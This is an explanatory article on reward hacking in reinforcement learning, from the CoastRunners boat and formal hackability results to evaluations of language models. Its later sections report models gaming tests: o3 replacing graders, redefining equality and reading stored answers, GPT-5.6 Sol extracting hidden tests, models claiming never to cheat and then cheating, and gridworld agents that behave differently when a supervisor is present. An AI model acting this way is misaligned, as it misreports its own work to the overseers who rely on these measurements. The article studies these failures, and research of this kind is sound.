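# Why AI systems trained to maximise reward can behave in unintended ways, and how human guidance is meant to prevent it

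## What is training by reward, and what does human guidance change?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used the method for programs that play games and control robots and, more recently, for models that write text and computer code. The designers decide what earns a high score but leave the system to find its own way of getting one, so the resulting behaviour can differ from what they intended. A much-cited example is a racing boat that OpenAI trained in 2016.

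The boat was in CoastRunners, a video game in which players race round a course. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark, a set of tests for comparing reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

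The trained boat did not finish the race. It circled in an isolated lagoon and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the assumption about the score was wrong.

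### Policy, reward and goal

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes training by reward in standard terms. At each step, the system takes an action, such as pressing a key, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. The system chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the system has done and observed so far. Training changes this policy. At the start, its choices are often close to random, and a few of them happen to earn reward. The algorithm raises the probability of those actions, and the system tries again. After many rounds, the policy can become skilled without anyone having shown the system a good move.

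An algorithm that looked only at the next reward would never learn to prepare for a later one, so training usually pushes up a sum of rewards over time. In a common version, later rewards count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps further on counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one if γ is 0.99, but less than a ten-thousandth if γ is 0.9. The discount factor determines how far ahead it is worth planning. A detour to a lagoon is worth making only if the points there, after discounting, count for enough when the boat turns off the course.

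OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to finish the race. That was the intended goal, and the game's score was a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stood in for it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's account, treated the boat as one case of a general problem. Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure, and this often works well. Researchers call it reward hacking, and many also call it specification gaming, when a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

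*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a paper on language models that write code, defines a hack formally. R is the proxy reward for a solution, such as its score on the tests used in training. R* is the solution's score on a better set of tests, which is never used in training and measures what the designers wanted. A solution is a hack when R is at or above a high threshold and R* is at or below a low one. In the boat example, R would be the game's score and R* would record whether the boat finished the race.

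Both halves of that definition matter, because an agent can behave in an unintended way without earning a high reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a toy boat race on a grid of cells, where the intended behaviour was to follow arrows round a circuit. The models saw the grid and the list of available actions, but no description of the goal or the rewards. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow cell and back off it. This loop closely resembles the one in CoastRunners, and Çağatan and Zhao call it reward hacking, but it earned an average visible reward of only 9.4, against 24.1 for a model from the Qwen family that completed laps. The CoastRunners boat circled because circling earned the most reward, but here laps earned more, so GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like a poor policy than a successful exploit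 of the score.

The same vocabulary applies to training language models. An action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. The grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, may be a program that checks only whether the final answer is right or whether the finished code passes its tests. This is called outcome reward because it depends only on the result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that current training pipelines use both such checkers and human feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the circling boat and a newer example, in which language models write the expected answers directly into their code to pass the tests.

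### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

Designers want to allow some surprising behaviour. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human expert would have recommended. The move, known as move 37, turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Leike and colleagues contrast it with cases in which a system exploits a bug in its simulator, and they say it is hard for designers to allow the first kind of surprise while preventing the second.

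The same training process can produce both inventive solutions and unintended ones. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare AlphaGo's Move 37 with the behaviour of a simulated robot that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The robot earned reward according to the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. They point out that this is a good sign for someone who studies learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its objective, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. They place the two solutions on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

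The cases differ in whether the reward matches the goal. In Go, a reward for winning matches what the designers want, so any legal move that makes a win more likely is welcome, however strange it looks. In CoastRunners, the score did not match the goal, and the same kind of search, guided only by rewards, led the boat to the lagoon. Suppressing unfamiliar behaviour would have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it would also have ruled out Move 37.

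### From Wiener's warning to the 2017 project

The argument is much older than the boat example. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in a lecture published in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction. People who had played against the programs reported real originality, including tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener rejected the popular view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

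Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. This is the problem of the proxy reward, though Wiener did not call it that. He also wrote that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

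More than half a century later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into a list of research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated these with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make more messes. They distinguished this reward hacking from negative side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because its reward takes no account of vases. Most of their examples were hypothetical, though they noted that learning systems were already exploiting glitches to win video games. They expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

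The same paper explained why it is hard to train a system on careful human judgement. A person who inspected an office for a few hours could say whether the robot had cleaned it well, but nobody has time to do this for every training example. Designers therefore use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a system can score well on these without doing the task well. One suggestion was to collect a limited number of careful judgements and train a model to predict the rest.

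Clark and Amodei published the boat example six months later, with three possible remedies. The first was to have the system learn from demonstrations. Nearly all human players try to finish the course, so a system that imitated them would do the same. The second was to have people evaluate the system's attempts or share control of it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. The third was to train the system on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, since racing games are usually about finishing. They acknowledged that this could fail, because a system that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little, and apply that conclusion in a setting where it matters a great deal. They did not report testing any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

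In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind announced a joint project on using human evaluation to train AI systems. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described the aim as removing the need for people to write goal functions, because a goal that is even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. People compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour, and a model fitted to their choices supplied the reward. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* reported Amodei's caution that the results held only for very simple environments.

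Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that the design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. People supplied the goal by indicating which results they liked. The system still worked out the behaviour by trial and error, and the human evaluator reviewed only about 0.1 per cent of what it did. WIRED described the project that year as using pointers from people instead of letting the system work out its own, possibly unpredictable, approach. That captures the hope behind the work but not the method, which still left the choice of approach to the system.

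### Where guidance can act

Human guidance is any training signal that comes from people, including comparisons, demonstrations, approval of individual steps and written principles. These signals can change the target the system learns to hit, the range of behaviour that training allows, and how far ahead the system plans for reward. Whether guidance makes a system more predictable depends on which of these it changes.

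In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human comparisons change what the policy is rewarded for. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the policy to score well on it. Someone who saw one clip of the boat circling in the lagoon and another of it heading for the finish would presumably prefer the second, and the reward model would learn to give circling a low score. The search for high-scoring behaviour is no more restricted than before, so it may still turn up behaviour that nobody expected. The reward model is also still a proxy, in this case for what people would say if asked.

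Human examples can instead limit the range of behaviour. Pure imitation uses no reward. A looser method starts with a policy learned from human examples, called the reference policy, and trains it further by reward while penalising it for moving too far from that reference. In CoastRunners, a boat kept close to human play would seldom circle in the lagoon, even with the misleading score, because human players seldom do. The same penalty makes it harder for a system to discover anything that people would not have tried. Leike and colleagues observe that imitating behaviour supplied by users does not typically lead to performance far above the human level. Developers of language models often combine this penalty with a reward model, so "RLHF" can refer to guidance that both changes what is rewarded and limits the range of behaviour.

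Approval of each step can reduce how far ahead the system plans. If an overseer judged each turn of the boat's wheel as it happened, and that judgement were the only reward the turn could earn, γ in the formula above would be zero. The turn that led to the lagoon would be reinforced only if the overseer thought it a good turn, however many points the boat later collected there. But if training also credits an action with approval of later actions, the system can still learn to set up future approval, and its planning horizon is as long as before.

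Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the algorithm to work out which actions caused a result, a task known as the credit assignment problem. A short horizon shifts this work to the overseer. Leike and colleagues warn that giving feedback on the value of individual actions requires the user to know roughly how to do the task well, and they list changing the planning horizon as one way to raise or lower a system's performance. An overseer who judged AlphaGo's moves one at a time, by the standards of human experts, would probably have marked Move 37 down, and under short-horizon training the win that followed would not have corrected the mark.

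## Why does a capable learner find routes its designers did not intend?

Many researchers expect behaviour like the CoastRunners boat's circling to become more common as learners improve. Their argument has three premises:

1. The proxy reward differs from the intended goal somewhere. At least one possible behaviour scores higher than the intended one but serves the goal less well.
2. The learner searches widely enough to try that behaviour.
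3. Training reinforces the behaviour, because it earned more reward than the alternatives.

If all three are true, training moves the policy towards behaviour that nobody wanted. The system need not understand that it is cheating.

The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, if the proxy ranks every behaviour exactly as the designers would, a wider search can only help them. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted, and it found Move 37.

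If the proxy has a flaw but the learner never tries the behaviour that exploits it, the system will look well behaved. A larger model, or the same model trained for longer, could still find the flaw. If the learner does try the behaviour but gets little reward for it, because an overseer marks it down or the learner performs it too clumsily, training will steer the policy away from it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* restates the argument for language models. Designers care about many things, such as truth, tone and safety, but a reward compresses them into a single number. Very different answers can therefore get the same score. For example, a flawed grader might rate a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof, and strong training then favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey adds that the grader and the model being trained adapt to each other, which can make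 the grader's blind spots permanent. It presents this account as a hypothesis that would unify many separate findings.

### A boat race with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. A race lasts 96 seconds, and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that finishes the course hits 60 targets and scores 600. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits 3 targets per lap, so its score depends on how fast it can turn.

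| Behaviour | Targets hit | Points | Finishes the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes half the course | 30 | 300 | No |
| Completes the course | 60 | 600 | Yes |
| Circles, 5 seconds a lap | 57 | 570 | No |
| Circles, 4 seconds a lap | 72 | 720 | No |

At first, a weak learner blunders about near the start. The further round the course it gets, the more targets it hits, so its score rises with its progress. If it wanders into the lagoon, it steers badly, takes 5 seconds a lap and scores 570. Finishing the course scores more, so training favours finishing. The designers see the boat race properly and conclude that their reward works.

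A stronger learner, trained on the same reward, can complete a lap in 4 seconds. Circling then earns 720, and training favours it. Both behaviours earn 600 at 4.8 seconds a lap, so a small improvement in steering past that point makes the boat switch from always finishing to always circling.

A stronger learner is also more likely to find the lagoon at all. Suppose the boat must make six particular turns in a row to enter the loop, and has a one in ten chance of making each turn while exploring. It will enter the loop about once in a million attempts. A learner that makes 10,000 attempts has roughly a 1 per cent chance of ever finding the loop, whereas one that makes ten million is almost certain to find it.

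The designers could add a bonus of 200 points for finishing, which would bring the total for finishing to 800. Circling at 4 seconds a lap would then earn less than finishing, but a boat that could lap in less than 3.6 seconds would still score more by circling in the lagoon. The bonus solves the problem only if no boat can lap that fast, or if the targets reappear too slowly to reward it.

### Which proxies are safe under any search?

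Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, using a second reward, the true reward, to stand for the intended goal. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy while lowering the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the invented race, π finishes the course and π′ circles at 4 seconds a lap. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

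Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are almost always trivial. When all policies are considered, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward gives every policy the same value, or if the two rank all policies in the same order. Any proxy that usefully simplifies the goal is therefore hackable.

The proof is easiest to follow for systems that can pick between two policies at random at the start and stick with the choice. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose another policy scores the same on the proxy as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best policy and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, but on the true reward it scores the same as a gamble with only a 50 per cent chance of the best. A gamble with a 60 per cent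 chance then scores lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable and contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the robot's proxy reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this omission is harmless, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. But if the proxy covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

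Even the first omission can be hacked if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy reward and 1 under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.5 under both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

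The theorem still applies even if the designers consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, for which non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues concluded that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or not using reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely a learner is to encounter it. For example, a dish-washing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would score badly on the proxy and very well on human values, but there is no need to worry that training will produce one. As they write, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem strongly supports the premise that proxy and goal differ somewhere,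 but it does not show whether a learner will reach that point or how much harm would follow.

### How much can a small omission cost?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled how much harm results when a reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They proved that, in this model, maximising such a reward eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included.

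The proof assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, but that resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. It also assumes that trade-offs that start out worthwhile eventually stop being so, for example because each further gain is worth less or requires giving up more of the other attributes. Finally, it assumes that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low, and that the system keeps optimising until it can get no more proxy reward.

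One example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If the other two attributes cannot fall below zero, full optimisation drives both to zero and raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, the overall value rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended lower than it began for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

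The floor at zero limits the loss in this example. The theorem's unlimited loss depends on an omitted attribute that can keep getting worse. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that stops while overall value is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed two ways to avoid the loss. If the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, gains in the proxy would be real gains. People could instead revise the reward at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. Each interval then brings an improvement, provided that the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and leaves them free to make the next revision.

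A reward can go badly wrong even when it omits nothing. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a system that waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate stage with a reward of −1, collects a large reward at the goal and returns to waiting. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal's reward is 20, a full trip earns 19 over about 102 steps, or just under 0.2 a step.

Now suppose the designers, who know that the intermediate stage leads to the goal, give it a reward of 1 instead of a penalty of 1. Under this proxy reward, staying there earns 1 per step, about five times as much as making the trip. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stops halfway and incurs the true penalty of 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives the formal treatment. They built the example to show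 that even slightly confusing a means with an end can be disastrous, and it doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes four ways this can happen, following Manheim and Garrabrant.

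Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. A basketball team that chooses players by height alone will get some good players, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best. Choosing by the measure still helps, but the real gain is smaller than the measured one. If half the variation in a test score comes from ability and half from luck, and both follow a bell curve, people who score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points above it in ability.

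Whether selecting for an imperfect measure still serves the goal depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, and selecting for the measure still selects for the goal. When huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error. Among those top scores, higher scores go with worse results.

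In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. For the boat, for example, more points meant more progress among ordinary attempts at the course, but not in the lagoon. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training an AI system to maximise that model's reward then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

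In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. According to the same paper, the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and its results might not hold for models that could.

### Testing the argument on more capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulators to test whether stronger learners exploit flawed rewards more. In one, the learner controlled a few cars among human-like drivers on a highway. In another, it set the level of restrictions during a COVID-19 outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth, it flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

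Researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulators. Each proxy gave something the wrong weight, measured the wrong thing or measured too narrow an area. The researchers trained policies on the proxies and checked those policies against a true reward.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
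| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
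| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The researchers mainly measured capability by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In the cases that went wrong, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

The clearest case involved cars joining a highway from a side road. The designers wanted short commutes and used the average speed of all vehicles as a proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the waiting ones, so average speed rose while the passengers in the waiting cars stayed stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew, much as the invented boat's does at 4.8 seconds a lap.

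Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. When they trained a Riverraid policy for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. Larger networks had not caused this problem with that proxy. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. These last two results fit the argument less well, because the policies lost true reward without gaining proxy reward.

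A sudden fall is hard to predict from earlier results. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the perspective of a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. A later study of the same simulator made health the true reward and cost the proxy. The experiments show that stronger optimisation can make two measures diverge, but people still have to decide which one they want.

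These networks were small and learned each task by trial and error. The trusted network for the highway merge had a single hidden layer of four units. The experiments gave early evidence that more capable learners can exploit a flaw that weaker ones do not, though for four of the nine proxies, larger networks did no harm.

### Why do so many proxies work?

A flawed proxy does not always lead to disaster. Exam results, sales figures and game scores are all imperfect measures, and people use them successfully every day. Even Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem shows that nearly every proxy is hackable, wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

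*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains both the successes and the failures by arguing that designers imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and choose a measure that tracks the goal within it. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic then means shorter journeys. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a side road, so the designers have no reason to consider whether the measure would reward doing so.

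Their formal definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a reference policy, such as normal human driving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. A proxy that leads to a modest improvement is not hackable in this sense, even if a better reward would have led to a larger improvement.

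Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings, three of them based on Pan and colleagues' simulators. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. When they trained policies on the proxies without restriction, true reward fell below the reference policy's level each time. In the traffic simulator, it fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In a test with language models, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. Laidlaw and colleagues chose these settings as examples of reward hacking, so the results show how a good correlation can break down but not how often it does.

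Pan and colleagues had already found that training on a proxy reward can do harm even when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. The correlation was positive in most of their cases, including several of the harmful ones. It was generally weaker for fully trained policies than for policies near the start of training, but it often remained high.

Proxies also work because people often stop before pushing them too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that true reward commonly rises and then falls as training on a proxy continues. The paper treats the two rewards as directions and measures the difference between them as an angle. If designers can put an upper limit on that angle, they can calculate when to stop training so that true reward is guaranteed not to start falling. Because this guarantee covers every true reward within the limit, including the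 least favourable one, training stops while most of the others could still increase.

As this objection shows, imperfect proxies can work well when their errors are modest, when the learner stays close to familiar behaviour, or when training stops early. But a proxy's success on the behaviour people have tested gives little evidence of how well it will work on behaviour that only a stronger learner would find. Ordinary data also contain few extreme cases, so it is hard to tell from them whether the proxy's errors follow a bell curve or include occasional huge ones.

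### Does a trained system aim at reward?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Turner rejects the common description of a trained system as maximising reward, as though the boat wanted points. On this account, if a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's responses to rubbish and bins, because it is dealing with them when the reward arrives. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened button-pressing. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no tendency to press it.

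Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such systems. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits this claim to methods that adjust a policy directly according to the rewards its own attempts earn. These include PPO, the algorithm that Pan and colleagues used for their traffic and COVID-19 tasks. The claim does not cover systems that plan by searching for actions with the highest predicted reward, because they are designed to maximise that prediction.

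Most of the argument still holds despite the objection, because reward hacking doesn't require a system that aims at reward. The argument needs only the claim that training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, and Turner agrees with that. The boat circles because earlier circling earned reward, and it can do so without any representation of points.

Turner's account limits the premise about search. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the highest-scoring policy depend on very thorough exploration, which practical systems don't do. Turner compares this with a person who has never tried a drug: however rewarding the drug would be, nothing forces them to travel across the world for it. A policy's existing habits affect what it tries next, so it may never discover a highly rewarded behaviour. The argument therefore supports a prediction about the routes a particular learner is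 likely to stumble on or work out, but it doesn't show that the learner will reach the highest possible score.

The distinction also affects what a system will do in new situations. Suppose the designers of the invented race add a switch that gives 1,000 points to any boat that touches it. A boat that had only acquired the habit of circling would keep circling, while one that chose its actions to get points would head for the switch once it had learned what the switch did. Both could have had identical scores in training. When several things go together in training, the reward cannot determine which of them a system learns to pursue, so a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

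A language model is more likely than the boat to be the kind of system that seeks points. It has learned about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about reward in ways that training could strengthen. Turner has since acknowledged that the 2022 essay overlooked this.

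## What unintended behaviour have reward-trained systems shown?

The early cases, such as the CoastRunners boat, the block-flipping robot and the cars that never merged, came from games and simulators. These systems had learned nothing beyond their own task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* pointed out in June 2025 that the boat had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the score.

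Language models can usually describe what their users want, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that recent models would claim never to cheat and then cheat anyway. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests given outside training. Models earn no reward for their scores on these tests, so cheating on them is not strictly reward hacking. METR treats it as a habit carried over from training, where similar tasks earned reward. That inference is reasonable, but outsiders can rarely check it because developers seldom let them see the training.

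### Tampering with the scorer

METR's clearest examples came from o3, an OpenAI model. One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote a program that found this stored answer and returned it. The program also switched off a step the scorer's timer relied on, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that every comparison with the right answer came out true. In a third, it replaced the function that graded its code with one that always gave a perfect score.

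The frequency of reward hacking depended heavily on the test. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30 per cent or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

METR suggested several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to think of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the two sets of tasks with different supporting software. It did not report an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

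The true rates may be considerably higher. On RE-Bench, METR looked for implausibly high scores. On HCAST, where scores are capped, it used another language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two cases, but the score search missed two others and the language model missed one. Some behaviour was also hard to classify. On a programming-contest task, the model often wrote code to read answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it acknowledged that the model had nothing to cheat with.

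METR also checked whether o3 had misunderstood its instructions. It asked the model ten times whether its plan in the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

METR then added four different instructions to an RE-Bench task to speed up a model-training script, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR conceded that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

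People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

A software engineer later repeated the training-script task in a one-week course project. A language model acting as judge marked all ten of o3's runs as cheating, and forbidding the specific shortcut didn't change the result. The number fell to three in ten when the prompt warned that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, then rose again when the engineer rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague. The samples were tiny, and the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples. Still, the result fits METR's suggestion that models may approach such tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution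 is part of the challenge.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

A year later, cheating was common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

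In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat runs that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds twice without cheating, succeeds six times by cheating, and fails twice without cheating. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, which would make its time horizon appear to be well beyond 20 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives a rate of 50 per cent, but from only four attempts. Similarly, when METR left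 out such attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. But it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

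METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it did not publish the rate. Sol sometimes revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR cautioned that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

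### Training on small grids

Tests of commercial models can't isolate the effect of reward, because the testers don't control the training. Çağatan and Zhao could isolate it in their grid puzzles, which include the toy boat race. They adapted nine puzzles from the AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and others designed in 2017 for simpler learning systems. In five of these, the system receives a visible reward, while the researchers also record a hidden score that measures how well it does what they want.

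In one test, a short route crosses a penalised square, but the visible penalty applies only while a supervisor is present. In another, the task is to water tomatoes, but the system can tamper with its own view so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden points in the first test, and 13.3 and 3.4 in the second. These averages do not show how often the model exploited the flaw in its 100 attempts.

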